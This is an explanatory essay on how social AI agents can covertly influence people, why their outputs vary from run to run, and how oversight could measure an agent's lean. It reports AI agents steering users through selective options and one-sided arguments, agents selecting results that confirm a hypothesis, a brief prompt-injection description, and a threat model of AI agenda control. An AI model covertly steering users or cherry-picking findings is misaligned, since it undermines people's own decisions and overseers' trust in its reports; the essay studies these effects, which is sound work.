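# Social AI agents and hidden influence: how they can shape people unnoticed, why their behaviour is random, and what oversight would need

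## What social AI agents are and when their influence is hidden

A social AI agent is a software system that runs on a language model, pursues a goal over several steps, and interacts with people or other agents as it does so. Travel assistants, customer sales agents, companion chatbots and automated forum accounts can all fit this description. These systems routinely influence people, because useful advice sometimes changes minds. The influence is hidden when a person does not notice where it comes from, whose interest it serves, or that it has affected them at all.

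A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers on a very large collection of human writing until its predictions are good, then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. On its own, a language model only produces text. To reply, it picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick normally involves chance, so the same question can get different answers.

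Suppose Maria has to choose a health insurer. If she asks a chatbot what a deductible is, it only answers that question, whereas an agent takes on the whole job. Maria gives it the goal of finding the cheapest plan that includes her doctor and covers her asthma medicine. Its memory stores her prescriptions and what she said last week. Its tools are other programs that the model's output can start, such as a web search, a price calculator or a form filler. It works in several steps, each depending on the result of the last. It collects forty plans, drops those that exclude her doctor, asks her how often she travels, works out yearly costs, and files the application.

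*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as software that can make plans to suit its context in "non-deterministic" environments, where the same action does not always have the same result. It grades these systems on five levels, by how much of the surrounding program the model's output controls. At the first level, the program just prints the model's text. At the second, the output selects which branch the program follows, and at the third, it selects which tool runs and with what inputs. The fourth level covers multi-step agents such as Maria's assistant, where the output also determines whether to continue and what to do next, though people still decide which tools exist. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code.

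The assistant is social because its work involves other parties. It questions Maria, bargains with an insurer's sales agent and reads what other customers have posted, and influence can pass in either direction through each of these contacts. Mitchell and colleagues note that "social ability" was already part of the idea of a software agent in the 1990s.

Philosophers commonly explain an agent's actions by its beliefs and desires, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI systems are not known to have such mental states. Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that agency arises in social relations, where people hold one another to account, so nobody can locate it inside a single system. They also see a motive for claiming that a model has agency, because blame can shift from the company to the software if the public thinks of the model as an agent. "Agent" is therefore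 best read as a description of how engineers have built a system, and "goal" as a target that somebody set or that training produced.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of influence. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's capacity to deliberate. Coercion restricts the person's acceptable alternatives. Manipulation covertly undermines the way the person decides, often by exploiting a weakness.

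Maria's assistant persuades her if it shows that, given her prescriptions last year, plan B would have saved her 400 euros. Her employer's benefits agent coerces her if it blocks her salary until she signs up for B. She still thinks clearly, and giving in may be sensible. The assistant manipulates her if it has noticed that she worries about her son and brings up children who were treated too late whenever she leans towards a cheaper plan.

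Manipulation does not require false statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as one special case of manipulation. It gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes, all of which a fact-checker could confirm.

Coercion and manipulation can be hard to tell apart when an agent controls which options a person sees. Suppose the assistant silently removes plan C before Maria sees the list. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system may exert coercive power when it hides some of the options a person relies on it to provide. But Maria feels no pressure and doesn't know that her options were restricted, so the case looks at least as much like manipulation.

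An agent's wording is also not enough to determine whether it is manipulating someone. Jenkins and colleagues describe a health agent that tells its user to stand up. This nudge serves the user if their vital signs suggest a risk, but it may be exploitation if the agent issues it mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules on customer behaviour. The researchers conclude that current frameworks cannot reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation in these systems.

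### Hidden source, hidden interest, hidden effect

"Hidden" covers at least three different kinds of ignorance, and Maria can suffer from any one of them alone.

First, the source of an influence can be hidden. For example, an AI agent posting as "Tom" on a patients' forum recommends plan B, states that insurer B pays for the posts, and gives reasons for the recommendation. Maria finds the reasons good and changes her mind. She knows that Tom's post persuaded her, and her only mistake is believing that Tom is a person.

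In a case of hidden interest, she knows she is dealing with an AI. Her assistant argues for plan B, and she could name the argument that persuaded her. But she does not know that the company running the assistant earns a commission only on plan B.

An agent's influence can stay hidden even when the agent fully discloses what it is and whom it represents. Insurer B offers its own agent, labelled as an AI that represents B, and Maria decides to discount whatever it recommends. The agent first asks about the worst illness in her family, then puts B's hospital cover at the top of the comparison. She picks B and is sure that the conversation made no difference.

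Definitions in the research literature often cover only part of this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. That definition covers the commission but not insurer B's own agent, whose objective anyone can guess. Carroll and colleagues observe that people may not know how a system decides, how developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and they leave open which of these should count. It is useful to distinguish the kinds because their remedies differ. An "AI" label addresses Tom and a notice about commission addresses the assistant, but neither does much about the order of a comparison table.

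The third kind is also the one that worried thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026, as Jenkins and colleagues report. The experts thought that slight, persistent influences may be more dangerous than overt attacks because they build up without people noticing. This judgement came from a three-day workshop and needs measurements to support it.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

One influential view holds that manipulation is essentially hidden. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They accept that the victim may lose money, but consider the loss of autonomy the deeper harm. Their view is attractive because, if Maria does not know that somebody is trying to steer her,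 she cannot take that into account by discounting the advice or asking someone else. The decision is to that extent no longer hers.

A good deal of manipulation happens in plain view. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are all rather hard to miss. Some philosophers have answered that manipulation only requires the intention to be hidden. Noggle replies with the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone and whose parent knows exactly what the teenager wants.

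The philosopher Michael Klenk adds further cases, some of them borrowed, in *(Online) Manipulation*. In one, a worker who wants a promotion openly tempts a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to drink. In another, a marketing expert nearing thirty recognises the baby-product advertisements that follow her around the internet and knows how the targeting works, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Defenders of the hiddenness view reply that an open influence is coercion if the victim cannot resist it, and that a victim who can resist but gives in has merely acted on bad reasons. This reply is consistent, but it implies that the marketing expert was not manipulated.

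Klenk's better argument against defining manipulation as successfully hidden influence does not rely on intuitions about cases. Under that definition, influence that the victim sees through no longer counts as manipulation. Whether a salesman manipulates would then depend on how alert the customer is, and luck could decide it. Worse, the victim might seem at fault for not noticing. Klenk expects this to lead to bad policy, because governments will find it easier to educate the public than to restrain manipulators.

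He proposes instead that someone manipulates when they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for it. On this account, manipulation is careless influence, and hiding the influence may help but isn't necessary.

For AI agents, it is sensible to distinguish manipulation from hidden influence and watch for both. From here on, manipulation means influence that bypasses or undermines a person's own deliberation, whether or not they notice it. Hidden influence is influence whose source, interest or effect the person misses. Influence can be hidden without being manipulative, as with Tom's sound arguments on the forum. A companion agent that sulks whenever its user logs off is manipulating the user openly. Tom would break a rule that required only disclosure, but the companion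 agent would not.

### Four tests, and why intent is the weakest

Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each can serve as a test for manipulation but has its own difficulty.

A system has an incentive to influence people, roughly, when doing so would raise the score on which developers train it. Carroll and colleagues define this precisely with a causal influence diagram, a chart of the system's decisions, what they affect, and what the system is rewarded for. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. If the developers of Maria's assistant had trained it on commission income, the path would run from its advice to her opinion of plan B, then to her signature, then to the reward. The diagram helps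 developers find such incentives, and changing the reward may remove the path. But a system may not act on such an incentive, and it can manipulate people without one, for instance by imitating manipulative passages from the novels and web pages in its training text.

It is hard to establish whether influence was hidden by asking the people affected. They can be mistaken about how a system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. To judge whether the influence caused harm, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Maria might have chosen alone, with a rival's assistant, or with a plain price list. Each baseline gives a different answer, and choosing between them is partly a value judgement. Influence can also be a system's purpose, as with a tutoring program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more.

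Many people would first judge whether influence is manipulative by whether it is intended. The definition of manipulation that Carroll and colleagues quote from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum requires influence to be intentional as well as covert. This works fairly well between humans but is harder to apply to software. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries many versions of a platform's interface and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. A developer might use such an algorithm to get more completed insurance applications. If one of a thousand variants mentions unpaid surgery bills just as the user hesitates, and completions rise, the algorithm keeps that variant without anyone having told it to frighten people, and perhaps without anyone having read the variant.

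Carroll and colleagues define intent without assuming that the system has a mind: a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. One proposal they review counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had an alternative, and could not expect to do better, judged by its own model of the world and measure of success. An investigator would need to know both to apply this test. In a language model, both are implicit in billions of numbers, and researchers have not agreed on how to extract them or on how much planning is enough to count as intent.

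Dropping intent altogether also creates a problem, because the definition of manipulation then covers too much. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that does something covert and harmful once, while trying out actions at random. They argue that this should not count as manipulation, because the system did it more or less by accident and does not keep doing it. Their notion of intent is meant to pick out systems that *reliably* act on their incentives. Outsiders can measure this reliability by running a system many times, without a theory of its inner life.

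Philosophers have been loosening the requirement of intent for humans too. Noggle cites Marcia Baron, who thinks it is enough that a manipulator aims to get her way and is reckless about the means. *Interpersonal Manipulation* presents manipulation as negligence about whether one's influence reveals reasons to the other person, so it can be unintentional. One option in Noggle's entry applies this standard to the makers rather than the machine, so that an algorithm manipulates if its designer did not take enough care to prevent it. This option looks the most workable for oversight, because documents and test results can show whether a company checked what its winning variant did to hesitant customers. Carroll and colleagues insist that talk of a system's intent does not absolve its designers.

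### Who may stand behind the influence

If the software's intent is a poor guide, the next question is whose purposes the influence serves. Jenkins and colleagues distinguish four possibilities, and Maria could encounter all of them in one afternoon.

- Another person may turn an agent on her. A broker could instruct his own agent to befriend people on the patients' forum and talk them into plan B.
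- Her agent may itself steer her in ways that undermine her choice, without any instruction to do so. Jenkins and colleagues note that models can pick up manipulative strategies from the human writing in their training data.
- An intruder may take over her agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page about plan B, and the model treats them as commands.
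- A business with a legitimate role may shape the agent's behaviour. It could be an advertiser, the platform operator, the model's developer or the supplier of a tool, and it works through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives.

Jenkins and colleagues stress that each of these needs different safeguards. Security engineers already look for intruders, but the fourth possibility is harder to deal with because no one has broken in and every step may be legal. A default that ranks partner insurers first can look like a routine design choice to everyone who worked on it. Maria would also find it hard to tell the four apart, because the sentence recommending plan B could be identical whether a broker, a quirk of training, a planted instruction or a commission agreement led to it.

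## Why the same agent behaves differently each time

Maria might try to find out why her assistant recommended plan B by giving it the same task again. The second time, it may well recommend plan C, although nobody has changed the assistant, its instructions or the plans. This variation starts with the choice of a single word.

### From scores to words

Before a language model adds a token to its text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

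`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)`

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is the probability of picking it, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The function exp raises the number e (about 2.718) to the given power, so every result is positive. Dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the assistant has written "I recommend plan" and only two continuations are realistic, B with a score of 2.0 and C with a score of 1.6. At T = 1, exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.6) is 4.95, so B's probability is 7.39 / 12.34, or about 60%. At T = 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4.0 and 3.2, and B's probability rises to about 69%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so any two options 0.4 apart would give the same percentages. B is more likely than C at every temperature, but its lead shrinks as the temperature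 rises and grows as it falls.

The program then decides by drawing a random number, so the process is stochastic, or governed by probabilities. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell were referring to this when they called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Salvaggio (2026) extends the phrase to agents as a "stochastic flock" in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*.

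Maria normally doesn't choose the temperature. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), vendors of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, prescribe a narrow temperature range. The setting may also add less variation than expected. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) set Google's Gemini 3 Pro to a temperature of 0.7 and still got identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs. The runs began to vary only after Mehta changed a second sampling setting.

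### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program takes the token with the highest score. The same question should then always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model computes each token's score from very long sums, and adding the terms in a different order can change the score's last digits. When two tokens are almost tied, those digits determine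 which one scores higher.

He shows that the order of additions changes mainly because the number of requests the server handles together varies. The software picks an order to suit the size of this batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common explanation, that graphics chips do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong. When he repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same chip, the results were identical to the last bit. Given the full set of requests, the server's output is completely determined, but Maria can't see anyone else's requests, so for her the result varies unpredictably.

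He measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When he replaced the calculations with versions whose order does not depend on the batch, all thousand responses were identical throughout.

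Making output repeatable slows the model down. A test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, a program for running language models, soon reduced this slowdown, and its *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average of about 34%. SGLang also lets users repeat a run at higher temperatures by fixing the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random draws. Whether a model's output can be repeated therefore depends partly on how its provider weighs speed and cost. Many systems still run without this repeatability, and *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) lists batching among the reasons its agents' results could vary by chance.

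### What memory, the web and other agents add

Fixing the seed and the order of additions makes only the model repeatable. Maria's assistant also reads its stored notes, live web pages and messages from the insurer's sales agent. Between two runs, an insurer may change a price, a search engine may reorder its results, and the assistant may store a note about the first run. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small differences in what tools return can send an agent down a different path even when it chooses tokens without randomness. In the same paper, further training that rewarded consistency significantly reduced the variation, so developers have some control over it.

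Other agents can make the variation larger or smaller. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), models that interacted repeatedly at temperature zero still behaved differently from run to run, because each run had its own starting conditions and the exchange could preserve or amplify those differences. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), which tested four small models at temperature zero, exchanging messages eliminated instability in two of them but made the other two unstable when the task had a "social" framing.

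### How small differences compound

An agent can seem very consistent at each step and still almost never repeat its whole path. Suppose an agent's task has 20 steps, and at each step it takes one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Two runs agree at a given step if both take the common option (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both take the rare one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so the probability that they agree is 0.82. The probability that they agree at all 20 steps is 0.82 to the power 20, or about 2%.

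The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a real agent reads its own earlier output before each new step, so an early difference may make later ones more likely. Runs that differ early can also reach the same result. For example, two runs may compare the plans in a different order and both choose plan B.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) followed this process through 60,000 runs of agents that fix bugs in real software. In one case, two runs of the same agent at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". Both are sensible ways to begin, but the first led to a search of one file and the second to a search of a whole directory. The run with the narrow search put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other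 run succeeded. For another of their agents, two runs typically first differed at token 5 at normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero, so lowering the temperature delayed the split but didn't prevent it.

Mehta measured how many different paths an agent takes on shorter tasks. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, and each question required facts from more than one text. The agents had only three tools, for searching, retrieving a text and submitting an answer, and needed about five steps on average. Even so, the average number of different action sequences in ten runs of a question ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Questions that took more steps also produced more distinct paths. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the large gap between the lowest and highest averages suggests that variation depends a good deal on the model.

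*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes that the order in which an agent calls its tools varies much less than the inputs it gives them. Maria's assistant might open the price calculator in every run but assume two doctor's visits in one run and six in another. That could change which plan comes out cheapest, but anyone who checked only which tools the assistant had used would see no difference between the runs.

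### Same data, different conclusions

The repair tasks have a right answer, which an automatic test can check. Influence is harder to spot where several answers are defensible, and the best evidence on such cases comes from coding agents that analyse data. These agents write and run their own programs and must make many choices that their instructions leave open. Maria's request for the "cheapest" plan is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean the lowest premium or the lowest expected cost over a year.

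In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Anthropic's Claude Code the same ten years of trading data on a large stock market fund and the same six hypotheses to test. They ran 100 copies on the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, all at a temperature of 1.0. The copies could not see one another's work, so random sampling was the only source of variation within each model.

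One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6% a year. The other sixty counted shares and found that it had fallen by about 5% a year. Both results are correct, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period. Agents that chose the same measure got nearly the same estimates. When the instructions defined the quantity exactly, as with the gap between the best buying and selling prices, all 150 agents found a decline.

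The choice of measure depended partly on the model. To measure trading volume, Opus agents chose dollars 80% of the time, while Sonnet agents split 50/50. To judge whether the market had become more efficient, 87% of Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures how well past price changes predict later ones, while all Opus agents used the variance ratio, which compares price swings over shorter and longer intervals. Gao and Xiao call these stable preferences "empirical styles". Someone who asked Opus about trading volume would therefore be told in four runs out of five that it had risen, and would have no reason to find fault with the report.

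Some preferences are so consistent that repeating a run does not reveal the options the agents leave out. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend over time. None compared each period with the one before, although that was the most common approach among human teams in an earlier, similar study. Gao and Xiao think the wording of the agents' instructions may have contributed.

Written criticism from other AI agents did not bring the agents' estimates closer together. When the agents then saw the five highest-rated reports, which disagreed about how to measure volume, 78 of the 90 agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao read this as imitation, since neither group had an analytical reason to switch.

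Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex on the politically charged question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent analysed the same survey data 20 times. The number of statistical models estimated per run varied widely, from 14 to 107 for Claude Code and from 2 to 58 for Codex. But Claude Code consistently included both the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving in the same main analysis, whereas Codex consistently examined them separately. None of the 342 models that the researchers sampled from human teams combined the two in this way.

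The agents' conclusions were steadier than their methods. Claude Code judged that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs, and Codex in 3 of 20. The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. With this instruction, Claude Code declared support in 18 of 20 runs, although its numerical estimates had barely changed. Codex rose only from 3 to 5. With 20 runs, a change from 3 to 5 could easily be chance, but a change from 2 to 18 is very unlikely to be.

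### Random in one run, predictable over a million

These studies show that an agent's behaviour is unpredictable in a single run but predictable on average. An agent's lean is its tendency to favour one defensible option over another, measured over many runs. A single output can't have a lean, just as a single throw of a die can't show that the die is loaded.

Suppose plans B and C are equally good for people in Maria's position, but the assistant recommends B to 60% of them and C to 40%. Maria sees one recommendation. If it is B, she has learned almost nothing about whether the assistant favours B, because an even-handed assistant would recommend B half the time. Even if she asked nine friends and found that six or more of the ten had been told B, an even-handed assistant would produce that result 38% of the time. An auditor would need about 200 runs to have a good chance of detecting that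 the assistant favours B.

With a million users, chance nearly cancels out. The assistant recommends B about 600,000 times, which is 100,000 more than an even split would give. If the runs are independent, random variation will rarely move this total by more than 1,000. These figures don't show how many people follow the recommendation, but the insurer behind plan B would notice the difference. A gap of 0.4 between two scores is enough to produce this lean, even without a hidden instruction.

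The table shows how temperature changes the effect of this gap.

| Temperature | Share recommended plan B | Extra recommendations of B per million users, compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 50,000 |
| 1 | 60% | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 190,000 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 480,000 |
| 0 | 100% | 500,000 |

Reducing the randomness therefore makes the lean worse. At temperature zero, rounding errors aside, every user in the same position gets plan B. An inspector who repeated the test would find the assistant consistent and might mistake that for neutrality. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports a similar effect in experiments with real models. Copies of the same model had to make matching choices in some games and different choices in others. At the lowest temperature available, they chose alike more often in all the games, including those where they needed to differ.

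Consistency does not guarantee accuracy either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent of the four models in Mehta's experiment, but 61% of its errors came on questions where it followed the same one or two paths in nearly every run, so asking again would not have exposed those errors.

An agent's average tendency can also shift while its single runs stay as unpredictable as before. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four models analyse three datasets in almost 5,000 runs, and an AI auditor discarded a third of them as invalid. In the remaining runs, agents with identical data and instructions still often reached opposite conclusions. The study also varied the persona in the prompt, from an analyst who found the hypothesis implausible to one who searched hard for confirmation. From the first persona to the last, the share of runs that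 supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Someone who read only one report from each persona could easily have missed this shift.

### Does randomness excuse the developer?

A company whose assistant has steered someone badly might reply that the output was random, and that nobody chose it or could have predicted it. This is often true of a single sentence. The developer cannot know what the assistant will tell a particular user on a particular day, and one bad recommendation is weak evidence of a bad design.

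Randomness doesn't excuse the developer for an agent's overall lean, because the developer shapes the probabilities. Training produces the scores, the developer usually recommends or sets the temperature, and a written instruction can shift the results dramatically, as it did with Claude Code's verdicts on immigration. The developer can't predict each response, but it can be expected to know roughly how often the agent will lean one way, just as a kettle manufacturer can be expected to know roughly how often its kettles catch fire.

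Developers can also measure the probabilities. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) describe an agent's choice with the formula Q = A_r(D, Ξ), where Q is the analysis it selects, r is its instructions, D is the data and Ξ is chance. Chance is only one of the inputs, and A, the rule that connects them to the choice, stays the same from run to run. Since an agent is a program, researchers can reset it, alter the data and run it again to see how its choices change.

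In one study, agents analysed simulated data in which every true effect was zero and were asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A sound test should report a significant effect in about 5% of such cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. Chance does not explain a rate of 88%, although the developers could truthfully blame it for the false finding in any one dataset. An agent's apparent restraint is not a reliable safeguard. In one application, GPT-6-Luna took explicit steps to limit its search, yet it chose the same analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was significant as when it was not.

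A developer could test Maria's assistant in much the same way, by running it several thousand times with the commission on plan B and several thousand with it on plan C. If the assistant recommended each plan more often when that plan carried the commission, the developer could not blame randomness for the pattern.

Such tests have limits. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that an agent's way of selecting settles into a stable pattern, and Mehta's statistics are valid only if no run affects the next. An assistant that remembers its customers and reads the live web meets neither condition unless the tester freezes its memory and saves copies of the pages. Developers cannot do this for every question users might ask, but they can for common questions about costly decisions, such as which insurer to choose.

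Measuring a lean also doesn't show whether anyone has done wrong. Plan B may suit 60% of customers better, in which case an even split would serve them worse. And the developer may not be responsible. The company that offers the assistant to Maria may have written the instruction that caused the lean, or her own request may have been vague. Gao and Xiao trace the split over trading volume to their own question, in which they didn't specify whether to count dollars or shares.

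## How an agent's preference becomes a person's own judgement

If an assistant recommends plan B to 600,000 of its million users, the insurer behind plan B gains only from those who follow the advice. An agent like Maria's has several chances to influence her during one task. It selects the plans she sees, argues for one, and then does the calculations and paperwork on that basis. When a friend later asks why she chose plan B, she may give the assistant's reasons and regard them as her own.

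### What the agent leaves out

Maria's assistant started with forty plans. Suppose it shows her three. She compares them carefully and picks the one she likes best, so the choice feels like hers, and among those three it is. But the assistant has already rejected the other 37 on her behalf. If it could predict how she would rank all forty, it could get her to choose any plan except her bottom two, without making false statements or arguing for it. For example, she would pick her thirtieth favourite if the assistant showed it beside two plans she likes even less.

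In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview from June, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organisation, describes three ways AI could erode people's ability to decide things together. Organisations may automate people out of decisions, AI systems may in effect join the group that decides, or people may keep all their votes while an AI system shapes which options reach them. Boudreaux calls the third agenda control and considers it the subtlest. He describes it as "practically invisible" because people never learn about the options the system has excluded.

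Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon had set out the theory in April in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026). They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle a matter if they agree. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the size of the smallest decisive coalitions and how many of their members are human. In a committee of five that decides by majority, for example, any three members are enough, so there are ten coalitions of three. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of those ten consists entirely of people.

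All five members of the committee could be human while an agent controls the agenda by deciding which proposals they read, so counting the humans would not detect this control. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend testing whether AI systems shape the options that reach human decision-makers. Their model gives a way to describe and measure a loss of control, but it is not evidence that one has happened.

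Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. The override rate is a poor guide to agenda control. Maria can reject plan B in favour of plan D, but not in favour of a plan she has never heard of, so an agent with complete control over her shortlist could still have a high override rate.

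Maria uses the assistant because she doesn't want to read about forty plans, and a human broker would shorten the list too. Leaving plans out is a problem only when the assistant does it for reasons she wouldn't accept, and she can't tell whether that has happened from the three plans she sees.

### Arguing for one side

An agent can also leave both options available and argue for only one. The best evidence of the effect is a randomised trial by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers published the results on 27 October 2026, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

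In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin studied 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, and estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. Participants then recommended whether the cooperative should expand or end the programme.

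The participants had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the share of participants who chose the option their agent favoured.

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
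| How to weight the farms | By production, or each farm equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences, or levels adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed over time with how much the others did, while a levels adjustment compares the two groups' productivity after allowing for other differences between them.

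As with trading volume, such choices can reverse a result. Suppose the programme leads farms to spend 10% more and harvest 5% more. Yield per hectare rises by 5%, but yield per euro spent falls by about 4.5%. A competent analyst could defend either measure, depending on whether the cooperative is short of land or short of money.

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent received its side in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that participants couldn't see. Its instructions were to argue for that side but stay honest, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

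Across the four decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time on average. Without any influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because coin flips unrelated to participants' preferences set the agent's side. On average, 86% of participants chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative. That is a difference of 72 percentage points, so on balance the coin determined about 72 of every 100 decisions.

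Timing probably helped the agent. Cornelißen reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and the researchers suspect that many participants had no opinion yet. In 39% of decisions the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal in a discussion pulls later judgements towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974.

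Participants who stated a preference before the agent made its case often changed their minds too. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The comparison is fair because the coin flip determined whether the agent agreed or disagreed. But the agent spoke first in 77% of decisions, so these percentages can be based on a few dozen cases at most.

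The researchers strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their influence, and Obozrevatel notes that the influence may be weaker in everyday work. The participants also knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. An agronomist with firm views on yields might have resisted more. But agents have preferences even when nobody assigns them one. Without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options, including the same final recommendation, in 91% of runs. An ordinary agent may argue less insistently than those in the trial, but it would nearly always favour the same options.

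### How working choices settle the conclusion

The researchers also randomly assigned the agent a side on the final recommendation, where its arguments had less effect. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, 54% of the analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, and 36% did so when it favoured the opposite. With about 25 people in each group, this gap of 18 percentage points is a difference of four or five people.

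That could be chance. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the agent had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. An unadjusted comparison of all the recommendations, including a third option besides expanding or ending the programme, gave p = 0.037. The main model, which adjusted for some of the participants' characteristics, gave p = 0.069. Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only differences in the expected direction. Counting both directions would roughly double the p-values, and neither result would then be significant.

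The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing the most flattering method afterwards. The delay hardly weakens the 86% result, which is far from 50% on any reasonable count. It would matter more for a result that was significant in one analysis but not in another, but the researchers followed their plan and reported no significant effect on the final recommendation.

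This still does not mean that the analysts made up their own minds about the programme. Obozrevatel reports that by this stage they were comparing numerical results with a threshold of a 3–4% gain in productivity. Suppose one measure shows a gain of 5% and the other 2%. Once the analyst has accepted the first measure, the agent no longer needs to argue for expansion, because the result is already above the threshold. In a supplementary analysis, the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations.

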